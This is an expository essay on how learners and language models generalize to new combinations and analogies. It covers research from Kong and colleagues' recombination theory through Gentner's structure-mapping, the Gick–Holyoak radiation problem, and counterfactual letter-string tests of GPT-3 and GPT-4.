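Kong, Xie and colleagues build their theory around this choice of level. Someone who has never seen a peacock eating rice can easily imagine it if she has seen a chicken do so. "Peacock and rice" is a new pair, but "beak and rice" is not, and a peacock has a beak. She takes the pecking from the chicken and the tail from other peacocks. Kong and colleagues prove that a system that has learned the lower-level parts can handle a new combination if, for each part, some training example covered the inputs it needs. Different parts may draw on different examples. The result holds however complicated the interaction between beak and rice is, as long as the training examples cover the inputs involved.

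In a later paper, some of the same researchers extend the idea from pictures to reasoning. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, start from a list of features that describes each problem. Suppose a problem may or may not have each of two requirements. If training includes problems with only the first, written (1, 0), and problems with only the second, written (0, 1), then (1, 1) never occurs, but both of its values do. The set of all recombinations contains every list that one can make by choosing, for each place, a value that occurred there in training:

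$$\Omega_{\text{CP}} = [\Omega_{\text{supp}}]_1 \times \dots \times [\Omega_{\text{supp}}]_K$$

Here Ω with the subscript "supp" is the set of training problems, and the brackets pick out the values that occur in one place. The receptionist's 28 cases contain every value of every feature, so her set of all recombinations has 1,000 members. The theory lets a researcher leave out recombinations that make no sense, such as a newborn on the contraceptive pill. A model generalizes compositionally if it gives the right distribution of answers on the training problems and on some larger set within the recombinations.

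Kong and colleagues distinguish two kinds of part that the model recombines when it solves a problem. A skill is a single operation, such as adding two numbers or substituting one expression for another. A routing mechanism determines which earlier result goes into which later operation. For example, someone solving a pair of equations may find from the first that *x* = 2*y* + 1 and then substitute this into the second. Substitution is the skill, and sending the result to the second equation rather than back to the first is the routing.

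A model gets only the finished text of a solution, so it has to infer what the parts are. Kong and colleagues prove that this is possible under certain conditions, including that each part leaves its own traces and appears in enough different surroundings. If "write the problem as two equations" always came before "isolate *x* and substitute", a model could treat the two steps as one routine. To separate them, it needs examples where the first step is followed by something else, such as subtracting one equation from the other.

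Even a model that knows all the parts may not know what happens when they meet. For this Kong and colleagues introduce the local witness. Let *U* be one choice within a solution, and *v* the values of the other choices that meet at it. The witness set contains every value of *U* that training has shown together with exactly those values:

$$\mathcal{W}_U(v) = \{\,u : \text{some training problem allows } U = u \text{ together with } v\,\}$$

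A new problem satisfies the condition if, at every such meeting point, the value it requires belongs to the witness set. Its parts then fit together without contradiction. If the choices at some meeting point never appeared together in training, the witness set there is empty and the guarantee no longer holds.

A woman who has changed from the ferry to the train at one port, and from the train to the bus in one city, can plan a trip that uses both changes, even if she has never made the whole journey. She cannot be sure of a journey that includes a change she has never made, even if she knows both lines, because the bus may leave from the other side of town. Likewise, felodipine and grapefruit juice interact through an enzyme in the gut, and the researchers had no record of that interaction.

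The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a model may still get a new meeting right by luck or in some other way. How much evidence the condition requires depends on how many features meet at one point. If three features with ten values each all meet at once, the witnesses have to cover up to 1,000 triples, as in the worst row of the table. If only two ever meet at a time, each two features have 100 pairs of values, which makes 300 pairs in all. A hundred cases can show all 300, because each case contains three pairs and the cases can be chosen so that no pair repeats. The counting argument gave 271 cases because the receptionist knew only the final score of each. A hundred are enough only for a learner that can see what happens at each meeting separately, so the theory first has to assume that the model has recovered the parts.

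### Practising parts and practising combinations

Kong and colleagues tested these ideas on a small language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They used 24 functions that each change a string of letters in a fixed way, and ten ways of passing one function's result to the next. The model saw only code names for the functions, such as f7 or f11, never their definitions. A task of length three applies three functions in a row.

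The model first learned to reproduce correct worked solutions through supervised fine-tuning. Then, in reinforcement learning, it produced 16 attempts at each problem and received a reward when the final string was right, regardless of the steps. The researchers knew exactly which combinations the model had practised, so they could test it on combinations it hadn't.

After supervised training on tasks of length three, the model solved 4.8 per cent of new tasks of length four. Adding reinforcement learning on single functions raised this to 14.8 per cent, while the same amount of reinforcement learning on tasks of length three raised it to 42.6 per cent. Every function had appeared in training in all three conditions, which differed only in the practice the model received.

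Part of the remaining failure may come from ordinary errors on individual steps. A model that gets each of four steps right 81 per cent of the time gets all four right about 43 per cent of the time, even if new combinations cause no extra trouble. Another of their experiments helps to separate these errors from the effect of new combinations by keeping the task length fixed. After supervised training, a model solved 83 per cent of length-three tasks whose combinations it had practised, but only 22 per cent of those with new combinations. Reinforcement learning then raised these figures to 98 and 55 per cent. New combinations were therefore harder even at the same length, both before and after reinforcement learning.

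To test the effect of missing parts, the researchers removed eight of the 24 functions, and every task that used them, from reinforcement learning. Performance fell on tasks that needed those functions. Practice on the missing functions alone helped somewhat, but the gain did not carry over well to longer tasks. Practice on tasks that combined the missing functions with others restored much more performance, and the difference persisted when the researchers extended training to 1,000 steps. Adding the isolated practice to the supervised stage instead hardly helped at all.

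The pattern was similar for routing. Removing one routing mechanism hurt performance, and practice on combinations that used the mechanism largely restored it. Practising short combinations worked better than practising long ones, perhaps because the mechanism is easier to identify when there is less around it. Supervised training also had to include all the functions. When it left out four of them, accuracy on new length-three tasks fell from 55 to 36 per cent, even though the model practised all 24 in reinforcement learning. Leaving them out made almost no difference on familiar combinations, so a test without new combinations would not have revealed the problem.

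This counts against a simple version of the sufficiency claim, in which a system that has learned each part separately is ready for any combination of them. A trainee who has read one leaflet about blood thinners and another about head injuries is less prepared than one who has followed a few patients with both. But the experiments also partly support the claim, because practice on some combinations helped with others, and the model had no labels identifying the parts. Kong and colleagues deliberately kept their tasks simple, and it is an open question how much of this holds for judgments where nobody can check the final answer.

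### What language models do with new combinations

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that anyone who can think one thought can also think its rearrangements, and that neural networks did not explain why. An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, trace how researchers later turned this argument into tests. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN, a set of commands such as "jump twice" that a network has to translate into actions. Networks that had mastered the training commands failed badly on new combinations of the same words. In 2023 Lake and Baroni showed that a network can reach human-like results if it is trained specifically for this skill. The same year, Nouha Dziri and colleagues found that large language models still struggled with tasks that require combining many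 steps.

Current models do better on tests of this kind but still do poorly on some. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on SCAN and three similar benchmarks. After supervised training, the Llama model scored 81 per cent on COGS, a benchmark in which the model turns sentences into logical formulas. In 2020, networks of the same general type scored between 16 and 35 per cent on COGS's new combinations. The hardest test was SCAN's length split, in which the model trains on short commands and has to carry out longer ones. The Llama model scored 11.9 per cent on it after supervised training and at best 23.4 per cent after reinforcement learning.

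Fu and Liu found that after supervised training, models tended to answer new commands with structures that had been frequent in training. When the models had several attempts per question, the gap between the two kinds of training nearly closed. So the models could often produce the right combination, but they ranked a familiar one above it. This fits Durt and colleagues' point that a model favours associations that occur often.

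Such tests have a weakness when the model was trained on much of the internet, because nobody can be sure that a combination is new to it. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, avoid this problem by showing the model every case and testing whether it finds the parts. Each case pairs a string of four letters with a grid of 16 cells. Every letter has two possible values, so there are 16 strings, and each letter controls four cells of the grid. The model must write a program that produces the right grid for each string.

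A program that has found the parts needs a table with (4 + 1) × 2 × 4 = 40 entries, because each of the four letters has two values, and each value takes one entry for the letter and four for its cells. A program that lists all 16 cases needs 16 × (4 + 16) = 320. Xu and colleagues combine the size of the table and a penalty for errors into a score from 0 to 100. When each letter controlled one row of the grid, five of the 11 models scored between 85 and 96. When each letter controlled four cells scattered at random, no model scored above 10. OpenAI's o3-mini made almost no errors in the scattered version, but it did so by listing the cases, and its programs needed a table of about 318 entries on average.

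The models in that study date from March 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Still, the result shows that a model can be good at finding parts when they line up with something familiar, such as a row, and poor at it otherwise. People had trouble with grapefruit juice for a similar reason. They already had the categories "drink" and "pill," but not "thing that disables an enzyme in the gut wall."

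One way around these limits is to change what the model sees. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) write that models able to solve superhuman tasks are still unreliable at composing familiar solutions into new ones. They study harnesses, which are programs that control what text a model receives. In their preferred design, a main model writes code that cuts a long document into pieces, sends each piece to another call of the model and combines the replies. Training on short tasks carried over to tasks 2 to 64 times as long, while the plain model improved less. A strategy also carried over between subjects, for example from sorting questions by type to finding spam.

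Their explanation is that every call receives the kind of input the model already handles well, even when the task as a whole is new. They call this being "locally in-distribution", and it resembles a practical version of the local witness condition. It works best when the pieces can be judged separately. To count the spam messages in a large archive, one can label each message and add up the labels, as in the first row of the table. But if a tenant wants to know which clause of a long lease matters to her, and clause 40 cancels clause 3, a call given only clause 3 will report a right she does not have. To avoid this, the main model has to put the two clauses in the same piece, which requires the relevance judgment that the tenant needed help with.

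These experiments mostly use models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the systems that solved open Erdős problems. A stronger model's training data probably includes more combinations of parts, which gives it more examples to draw on. That should make failures rarer, but it also makes them harder to predict, since nobody has a list of the combinations a large model was trained on.

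### Why clean parts are not enough

Research on what goes on inside neural networks suggests that we should expect a network to sometimes represent the parts of a situation correctly and still misjudge the whole.

A network stores the content of a sentence as a vector, a long list of numbers. If it simply added up a vector for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would come out the same. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks solve this by attaching each word to a role, such as subject or object. In their formula, *f* is the vector for a word, *r* is the vector for its role, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one by every number in the other:

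$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

*W* and *b* stretch, rotate and shift the result. McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to the internal vectors of seven language models. When they replaced the original vectors with the ones from the formula, the models behaved almost as before. They also moved "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer in the vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", and the model then behaved as though it had read about a clever lawyer.

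The formula even worked for pairs left out of the fitting, such as "scientist" in the role of subject. This is good evidence that the models encode words and roles systematically. It is weaker evidence about situations that are new to the models, because they were surely trained on many sentences with a scientist as the subject.

A little algebra shows why such an encoding does not settle a judgment. Suppose a later part of the network reads a score off the vector by multiplying it with fixed numbers *q* and adding up the results:

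$$q \cdot E = q \cdot b + \sum_i q \cdot W(f_i \otimes r_i)$$

Each word in a given role adds a fixed amount to the score, whatever else is in the sentence. With three roles and ten possible words for each, this is the additive formula with its 28 numbers. The network can perfectly represent "bang on the head" as the complaint and "blood thinner" as the medicine, even if it was never trained on that combination, and still give the patient too low a score. To do better, its later layers must compute something from the two together. They learn to do this from cases that contain both, or from cases that share the lower-level parts responsible for the combined effect, such as other injuries in patients whose blood clots slowly.

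A network can also represent a phrase badly, which can make it worse at handling new combinations. An and Du measured how well a network's state for a whole phrase follows from its states for the parts. They trained small networks from scratch on commands similar to SCAN's, with meaningless words inserted, so that "foo jump bar thrice" still meant three jumps. The more of these words they added, the less the state for the whole followed from the states for the parts. This mismatch accounted for about 73 per cent of the variation in how well these networks handled new combinations. When An and Du trained networks to keep the mismatch small, accuracy on new combinations improved.

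## How does an analogy pick out the features that matter?

Recombination works when a new case contains parts the learner has met before, but an analogy can help even when two situations have no objects in common. Suppose a drone maker wants to charge customers by the flight hour instead of selling them drones, while it keeps the drones and pays for their maintenance. Its managers have never run such a business, so they look for one to compare it with. *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* uses this example to explain the steps of analogical transfer.

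Retrieval means thinking of a possible source. The managers will probably think of razors first, because a razor is also a lasting product that brings in regular payments for blades. Mapping means lining up the relations in the source with those in the target. The razor is a poor source here because a razor company profits from blades, while spare parts would only cost the drone company money. Rolls-Royce is a better source. Under "power by the hour", which it pioneered, it keeps ownership of its jet engines, earns money according to their use and bears risks that customers used to bear. Matching means choosing between sources after mapping each one.

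People then use what they know about the source to infer something about the target. An idle engine earns Rolls-Royce nothing, so the managers can expect every broken drone to cost them fees as well as repairs. When they sold drones, the hours a customer's drone spent in the workshop hardly mattered to them. The comparison with jet engines shows them that those hours now matter a lot, which the comparison with razors would not have shown.

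### Why the sun's heat stays behind

In *Structure-Mapping*, Gentner (1983) explains which features people keep when they map one situation onto another. Her main example is the comparison of an atom to the solar system.

Gentner sorts what people know about a situation by its form. An attribute describes one object, as in YELLOW (sun). A relation connects two or more objects, as in REVOLVES AROUND (planet, sun). A higher-order relation connects whole statements. CAUSE, for example, can connect the statement that the sun attracts the planet with the statement that the planet revolves around the sun.

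Someone who hears that an atom is like the solar system pairs the nucleus with the sun and the electron with a planet. According to Gentner, she then drops the attributes and tries to keep the relations. She also prefers relations that belong to a connected system over isolated ones, which Gentner calls the systematicity principle. The result looks like this:

| Solar system | Atom | Reason |
|---|---|---|
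| YELLOW (sun) | dropped | attribute |
| ATTRACTS (sun, planet) | ATTRACTS (nucleus, electron) | part of a system |
| DISTANCE (sun, planet) | DISTANCE (nucleus, electron) | part of a system |
| REVOLVES AROUND (planet, sun) | REVOLVES AROUND (electron, nucleus) | part of a system |
| MORE MASSIVE THAN (sun, planet) | MORE MASSIVE THAN (nucleus, electron) | part of a system |
| HOTTER THAN (sun, planet) | dropped | isolated relation |

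HOTTER THAN has exactly the same form as MORE MASSIVE THAN, and both are true of the sun and its planets. But mass affects the other relations in the table and heat does not. Let *F* be the force between the sun and a planet, *m* a mass, *a* an acceleration, *R* the distance and *G* a constant. Then

$$F = \frac{G\,m_s m_p}{R^2} = m_s a_s = m_p a_p \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{a_p}{a_s} = \frac{m_s}{m_p}$$

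The sun has about 333,000 times the mass of the Earth, so the force between them accelerates the Earth 333,000 times as much, and the Earth does nearly all the moving. If the planet were the heavier one, the sun would revolve around it. The equations for this motion do not include temperature. In the atom, electric charges replace the masses in the formula for the force, but the rest stays the same. A hydrogen nucleus has about 1,800 times the mass of an electron, so the electron does nearly all the moving. Gentner does not assume that listeners know the equations, and thinks it is often enough for them to sense that force, mass and motion are connected.

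The same preference determines what people take from the analogy between heat and water, which teachers use to explain why a house gets cold in winter. A listener knows that a container of water can have a lid and that a hole in the container makes the water flow out. The fact about the lid is isolated, while CAUSE connects the hole to the flow. So she thinks of heat escaping through gaps in the house rather than of the roof as a lid.

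Gentner rejected a simpler rule, that people carry over whatever is appropriate, as too vague. Her own rule refers only to the form of the description, so it needs no prior judgment about which features matter. This makes it attractive for the selection claim, because it excludes the sun's colour and temperature just for being unconnected to the rest of the description.

She also had evidence that people interpret analogies in roughly this way. In one set of studies, people wrote down their interpretations of comparisons such as "A cigarette is like a time bomb", and other people classified each statement as an attribute or a relation. The interpretations contained more relations than attributes, but the same people's descriptions of objects did not. The people who wrote the interpretations also found an analogy more apt when they had written more about relations in interpreting it.

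The rule determines which conclusions a listener considers, and Gentner treats whether they are true as a separate question. For example, the analogy between the solar system and the atom is coherent, but it suggests that electrons travel along orbits, an idea physicists rejected long ago.

### The general and the doctor

Mapping begins only once someone has thought of a source, and the best-known experiments on analogy show how often people fail to think of one. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, used a problem devised by Karl Duncker. A doctor must treat a patient whose stomach tumour cannot be removed by surgery. Strong rays would destroy the tumour, but also the healthy tissue in their way, while weak rays would harm neither. A good answer is to aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they add up only where they meet. Only 2 of Duncker's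 42 subjects found this answer, and both needed prompting.

Gick and Holyoak gave students a story that contains the same idea. A general wants to capture a fortress in the middle of a country. Many roads lead to it like the spokes of a wheel, and the dictator has mined them so that small groups can pass safely but a large force would set off the mines. The general splits his army into small groups, sends each down a different road, and has them all arrive at once. In the mapping, the general corresponds to the doctor, the army to the rays and the fortress to the tumour.

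In one experiment, researchers let students reread the story while they worked and told them that it might give them hints. Of these students, 76 per cent proposed converging rays, at least in part, compared with 8 per cent of students who had no story. A third group read about a general who splits his army in the same way to stage a parade that the whole country can see. This story had the same solution, but its problem had much less in common with the doctor's, and 49 per cent of the group proposed converging rays.

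In the next experiments, Gick and Holyoak disguised the story as material for a memory test. Students memorized it, in one experiment along with two irrelevant stories, and then tried to solve the doctor's problem. Gick and Holyoak told some of them that one of the stories might help, but not which one or how.

| What the students had | Found the converging rays |
|---|---|
| No story | 8% |
| Three memorized stories, no hint | 20% |
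| Three memorized stories and a hint | 92% |
| Only the fortress story, before a hint | 43% |
| The same students, after a hint | 76% |

The students without a hint remembered the story, recalling about 34 of its 43 statements on average, compared with 32 in the group with a hint. But 12 of the 15 said it had not occurred to them to use any of the stories, and Gick and Holyoak suspect that only one of the three who found the solution got it from the story about the general. Reading the story partway through the problem didn't help people think of using it either.

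These groups were small, with 12 and 15 students in the experiment with three stories, but Bauernschmidt repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that students with a hint did significantly better. In Pedone's (2001) summary of the 1980 and 1983 experiments, about 10 per cent of people found the solution without a story and about 30 per cent after reading one, while a hint added roughly another 50 per cent.

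Most of these students could use the analogy, but far fewer noticed it on their own. This matters for the selection claim because a person can have the right precedent in memory and know how to apply it, yet not think of it when it would help. This happened to the school that moved its exam to pupils' homes without thinking of homework.

Gentner suggests that people can find a closely similar case in memory through its objects as well as its relations, but a remote analogy only through its relations. This would explain why a tumour reminds a doctor of other tumours rather than of fortresses. But close cases are less instructive, because they have so much in common that it is hard to see which part is crucial. She describes someone trying to understand how water flows through a narrow section of pipe. He first thought of water in a pinched hose, then of trains speeding up and slowing down,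 and finally stated the general principle that velocity rises and pressure falls where the pipe narrows.

Gentner's encyclopedia article *Analogy* (2025) still lists two findings from this period: people often fail to recall analogous cases they have stored, and the cases they do recall tend to share surface features with the problem. She adds that other researchers later disputed both. The 1980 experiments are probably a harsh test, since students had little reason to connect a memory test with a medical puzzle. But people often learn something in one setting and need it in another.

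### More stories, and the wrong story

In *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) found that adding a statement or diagram of the general principle to a single story did little to make students apply the story unprompted. Reading two different stories with the same solution worked better. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) recount that the students who best described what the two stories had in common were also the most likely to solve the doctor's problem. Such a description, called a schema, leaves out the general and his soldiers and keeps the idea of splitting a force and letting it converge. Later experiments did not always find a benefit from reading two stories, especially when the problem came up in a different setting from the stories.

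This gives some support to the sufficiency claim, because anything trained on a huge amount of text has learned from many more than two stories of each kind. But a larger stock of sources also includes more that seem to fit a new problem and don't. In their first experiment, Gick and Holyoak gave ten students a version in which the general digs a tunnel under the mines. Eight of them suggested operating to clear a path for the rays, although the problem states that surgery is impossible. Five of ten students who were given no story suggested the same.

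An analogy that points people to useful features may also lead them away from others worth considering. Among students without a story, 28 per cent suggested treating the healthy tissue, for instance by shielding it or making it less sensitive, compared with 2 per cent of those with the fortress story. In the story nobody can make the villages bomb-proof, so perhaps it didn't occur to the students who had it that a doctor might protect the tissue.

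Most experiments supply only one source, so participants don't have to choose among several. *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* describes a study with two sources and two business problems. Even with a hint, the 199 human participants found only 20 to 40 per cent of the valid matches, though 70 to 75 per cent of the matches they made were correct. Language models tended to find nearly all the valid matches but also made many false ones. False matches have been costly in business. Kodak, for example, had done well by copying the razor business, with cheap cameras and profitable film, but then treated digital images as another kind of film.

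### Who writes down the relations?

Gentner's rule works on a description that somebody must first produce. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, objected that much artificial intelligence research starts from hand-coded descriptions. They argue that leaving out high-level perception, the process of making sense of complex data at an abstract level, gives a distorted picture of thinking.

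Critics have targeted BACON, a program that rediscovered Kepler's third law, which states that the cube of a planet's distance from the sun divided by the square of its orbital period is the same for every planet. BACON's designers gave it only the distances and periods. Kepler had no table limited to these two quantities, and he spent years on other ideas before he compared them in the right way.

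The same objection applies to the solar system and the atom. HOTTER THAN was isolated only because of how Gentner described the solar system. A climate scientist, who cares about how the sun warms the planets, might describe it differently:

| | Gentner's description | Climate scientist's description |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | MORE MASSIVE THAN (sun, planet) | MASSIVE (sun) |
| Motion | REVOLVES AROUND (planet, sun) | ORBITING (planet) |
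| Heat | HOTTER THAN (sun, planet) | CAUSE [HOTTER THAN (sun, planet), WARMS (sun, planet)] |

Every entry is true. Gentner herself points out that, logically, one can always rewrite a relation as an attribute, and the climate scientist has done this with mass and motion. Under the same rules, MASSIVE and ORBITING now drop out because they are attributes, while HOTTER THAN carries over because it belongs to a connected system. The listener concludes that the nucleus is hotter than the electron and warms it, although neither the rules nor the solar system has changed.

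Gentner's answer is that the description should reflect how people actually think about a situation, not everything that is logically possible. This works well for the solar system, because people learn at school to think about it in terms of gravity and orbits. But the theory assumes that people already have a way of seeing the situation, and there is no usual way of seeing a situation that nobody has faced before.

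Wording alone can make the useful feature of a problem easier to find. Duncker found that more people thought of converging rays when he described the same medical problem using "particles" instead of "rays". Gick and Holyoak explain that people don't naturally think of a ray as something one can divide, whereas particles are obviously separate.

The description also has to be at the right level of detail. In the fortress story, a large force would set off mines that destroy the army itself, whereas in the hospital, strong rays would destroy healthy tissue and be unharmed. Described this way, the army and the rays play different roles and the analogy fails. It succeeds if the solver describes both simply as cases where a direct attack at full strength is impossible. Gick and Holyoak suggest that the best level is the one at which the two situations correspond most closely, but a solver can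 only find that level by comparing them, so she must already have thought of the source.

Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998) defend the division into steps in *Analogy Just Looks Like High Level Perception*. They argue that researchers broadly agree on the usefulness of treating retrieval, mapping and the abstraction of a common system as separate processes, and that mapping is the same process whatever the subject. The rules that connect the sun with the nucleus also connect the general with the doctor, so nobody has to write new ones for medicine. This makes the mapping a real achievement even if a programmer supplies the descriptions.

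A reasoner can also change the description of the source or the target to improve the match, a process called rerepresentation (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025, *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*). For example, "the planet is smaller than the sun" can become "the sun is larger than the planet". Similarly, "the general captures the fortress" and "the doctor destroys the tumour" contain different relations, but the relations match if both are described as overcoming something.

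This reply shows that mapping and description can be separate and still influence each other. It doesn't explain where the relevant relation comes from when nobody has included it. Suppose the school describes its old exam with statements such as SUPERVISES (teacher, pupils) and SIT IN (pupils, hall). Mapped onto the exam at home, these raise sensible questions about who will supervise and where pupils will sit. Restating them won't reveal that some pupils have noisier rooms than others. The question comes up at once if the description also includes

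$$\text{CAUSE}\,[\text{SHARE A ROOM (pupils)},\ \text{EQUAL CONDITIONS (pupils)}]$$

because nothing at home corresponds to the shared room. But a school that had thought to write this down would already have seen why the room mattered.

The critics' own alternative has a similar gap. Chalmers and colleagues describe a program that builds its descriptions while it looks for correspondences, so that each can influence the other. It works on letter puzzles, such as what "lmn" should change to if "abc" changes to "abd". Most people say "lmo", because they see the "d" as the letter after "c". Someone who sees it simply as a "d" will say "lmd". The program can revise such descriptions as it works, which Gentner's rules alone do not allow. It does so with small pieces of code called codelets. Burns (1995), in a review of *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, notes that one might criticize these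 because the designer coded them in advance. The program therefore selects among descriptions that its designer had already thought of.

### Alike in which respects?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman had raised the underlying difficulty twenty years before Chalmers and his colleagues. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), he argued that any two things are alike in countless respects, so calling them similar conveys little until someone specifies the respect. At an airport check-in, for example, an onlooker may notice the shape, size and colour of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers about where they are going and whose they are. Which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them and why.

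Counting shared properties does not help. Suppose every set of things counts as a property, namely that of belonging to the set. If the world contains only A, B and C, then A and B belong together to two sets, {A, B} and {A, B, C}. The same is true of A and C, and of B and C. In a world of *n* things, any two of them share exactly

$$2^{\,n-2}$$

sets, because each of the other *n* − 2 things can be either in or out. By this count, a tumour is no more like another tumour than it is like a fortress. People obviously don't give every set equal weight, but then something has to explain why they favour the properties they do.

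Goodman had proposed an explanation in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He invented the word "grue" for things that are examined before a certain future date and are green, or are not examined before then and are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But they disagree about emeralds first examined after that date. Everyone expects those emeralds to be green. Goodman argues that they expect this because people have often used "green" to generalize from known cases to unknown ones and have never used "grue" this way. He calls a predicate with such a history entrenched.

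This supports the sufficiency claim for familiar predicates. If past use decides which features people should generalize from, then precedents contain the information needed to judge relevance, and text is an excellent record of past use. A system's training text will include millions of generalizations that use "green", while "grue" will appear mostly in philosophy.

Entrenchment gives much less help when the predicate that matters is new. When doctors first wondered which other juices might strengthen felodipine, entrenchment would have wrongly favoured "citrus juice", a predicate people had used for centuries, over "juice that disables CYP3A4", which nobody had used. Goodman does allow a new predicate to inherit some entrenchment from related ones, and pharmacologists had long classified substances by the enzymes they block, but this helps only after somebody has thought of the new predicate.

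## How well do language models carry analogies into unfamiliar material?

Researchers have tested whether language models reason by analogy by giving them letter puzzles in shuffled alphabets. People learn as children which letter comes after d, but they have had no reason to learn which one follows k in the order x, y, l, k, w, b. That relation has no history of use, like the predicate Goodman invented a word for. A model that solves a puzzle in the usual alphabet but fails in a new one may have followed a familiar sequence without finding the relation that the puzzle is about.

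### GPT-3 and the students

The argument began with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave it and a group of college students four kinds of analogy problem. (Keith Holyoak is the psychologist who had tested the story of the general and the doctor four decades earlier.)

One kind of problem that Webb and colleagues gave GPT-3 was a grid of digits with the last one missing, modelled on Raven's matrices, a widely used intelligence test. If the rows are 1 3 5, 2 4 6 and 3 5 ?, the missing digit is 7. They designed this format for their study, so it could not have been in GPT-3's training data. GPT-3 still did better than the average of 40 students on every type of grid, although the best student made no mistakes.

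Another kind of problem was letter puzzles like those Chalmers and colleagues' program works on. In harder versions, the string to change has doubled letters, such as i i j j k k l l, or consists of words. For example, if a b c becomes a b d, then "cold, cool, warm" should become "cold, cool, hot". GPT-3 beat the average of 57 students on these puzzles too. On analogies between pairs of words, it matched or beat people on three of four collections and did slightly worse on the other.

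People clearly did better than GPT-3 only with stories. They read one story and chose which of two others was more analogous to it. Both contained the same kinds of events as the first story, but only one had the same pattern of cause and effect. For example, a man who insults his boss and therefore loses his job goes through the same events as a man who loses his job and therefore insults his boss. Fifteen of the 54 students tested chose correctly every time. When the stories were about different subjects, GPT-3's choices were not reliably better than chance. Its successor, GPT-4, did better in an initial test.

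Given only the radiation problem, GPT-3 suggested injecting a source of radiation into the tumour. When the story of the general came first, it suggested converging rays. When two irrelevant stories were added, it suggested the injection again until the prompt told it to consider the stories. Students in 1980 behaved in much the same way. Psychologists have written about this problem for decades, so the solution was probably in GPT-3's training data, but GPT-3 still didn't produce it without help.

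Webb and colleagues point out that nearly all of these tests put the source right next to the target, so they test whether the solver can map a source onto the target but not whether it can think of one. A person can search her memory for a similar earlier situation. GPT-3 had no memory of particular episodes, and once the general's story was no longer in its input, it suggested the injection again.

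### The same puzzles in a reordered alphabet

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, doubted that the results showed a general ability. Webb and colleagues had conceded that a number of web pages discuss letter-string puzzles, so GPT-3 may have trained on some. Hodel and West therefore changed the puzzles in two ways. They increased the step from one letter to two, and they put the alphabet in a random order, which they printed at the top of each puzzle. The new order began like this:

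x y l k w b f z t n j r q a …

Here is the same puzzle in both alphabets:

| | Ordinary alphabet | Reordered alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Example | a b c d → a b c f | x y l k → x y l b |
| Change in the last letter | d to f, two places on | k to b, two places on |
| Puzzle | i j k l → ? | t n j r → ? |
| Answer | i j k n | t n j a |

In both columns, the solver has to find how far the last letter moved and then move the last letter of the new string equally far. Let *p* be a letter's place in the alphabet that the puzzle uses. In the reordered alphabet, the place of the new letter is

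$$p(\text{r}) + \big(p(\text{b}) - p(\text{k})\big) = 12 + (6 - 4) = 14$$

and the fourteenth letter is a. A solver who just copies the b answers t n j b. A solver who moves two places on from r but goes by the ordinary alphabet answers t n j t.

The answer t n j t is a relevance error. The usual order of the alphabet matters in almost every precedent that involves ordering letters, but it doesn't matter in this puzzle. The solver doesn't have to discover this, because the puzzle states which alphabet to use.

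Hodel and West gave the altered puzzles to 121 undergraduates, who did about as well as on the originals. The original study's lead author had expected people to find them much harder. GPT-3 solved fewer than 10 per cent of the puzzles in four of the six types. It did as well as before only when it had to remove a repeated letter or sort the letters, neither of which requires a letter that isn't already in the string.

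Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, varied the material more systematically. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet to new places, and also made two alphabets out of symbols. Across all alphabets, people solved 75 per cent of the puzzles, GPT-3 49 per cent, GPT-4 45 per cent and GPT-3.5 35 per cent. People did about equally well however many letters had moved. The models did worse with the reordered alphabets, and worse still with symbols.

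Lewis and Mitchell also compared the kinds of mistakes people and models made, because these puzzles have no single correct answer. In a sample of wrong answers, 39 per cent of those from people followed a reasonable alternative rule, such as copying the last letter from the example, compared with 22 per cent of GPT-4's and 6 per cent of GPT-3's. The models sometimes used the ordinary alphabet instead of the one in the puzzle, which people hardly ever did.

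Even on problems using the ordinary alphabet, Lewis and Mitchell found that people did better than GPT-3, while Webb and colleagues found that they did worse. Lewis and Mitchell recruited people online who had a perfect approval record, and warned them that they would lose their $7 if they failed two attention checks. These people did better than the students Webb and colleagues tested. "Human level" therefore depends partly on which people take the test and how hard they try.

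### Was it only counting?

Webb and his colleagues replied that the altered puzzles mostly showed a weakness in counting. Language models are bad at counting the items in a list, and a solver needs to know a letter's place in the list to solve a puzzle in an unfamiliar alphabet. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) tested this in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, using a version of GPT-4 that can write and run code.

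Without code, GPT-4 solved 21.7 per cent of the reordered puzzles. When it could run code, it did about as well as people, and the small remaining difference could easily be due to chance. The same version solved only 22.5 per cent when told not to run code, so the gain came from the code. GPT-4 wrote the code itself, without advice on how to approach the puzzles, and used it only to convert letters to their positions in the alphabet. Reasoning in words before answering helped GPT-4 somewhat, but it still did much worse than people.

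Webb and colleagues also asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the reordered alphabet. It was right only 10.8 per cent of the time, even though the letters were never more than two places apart.

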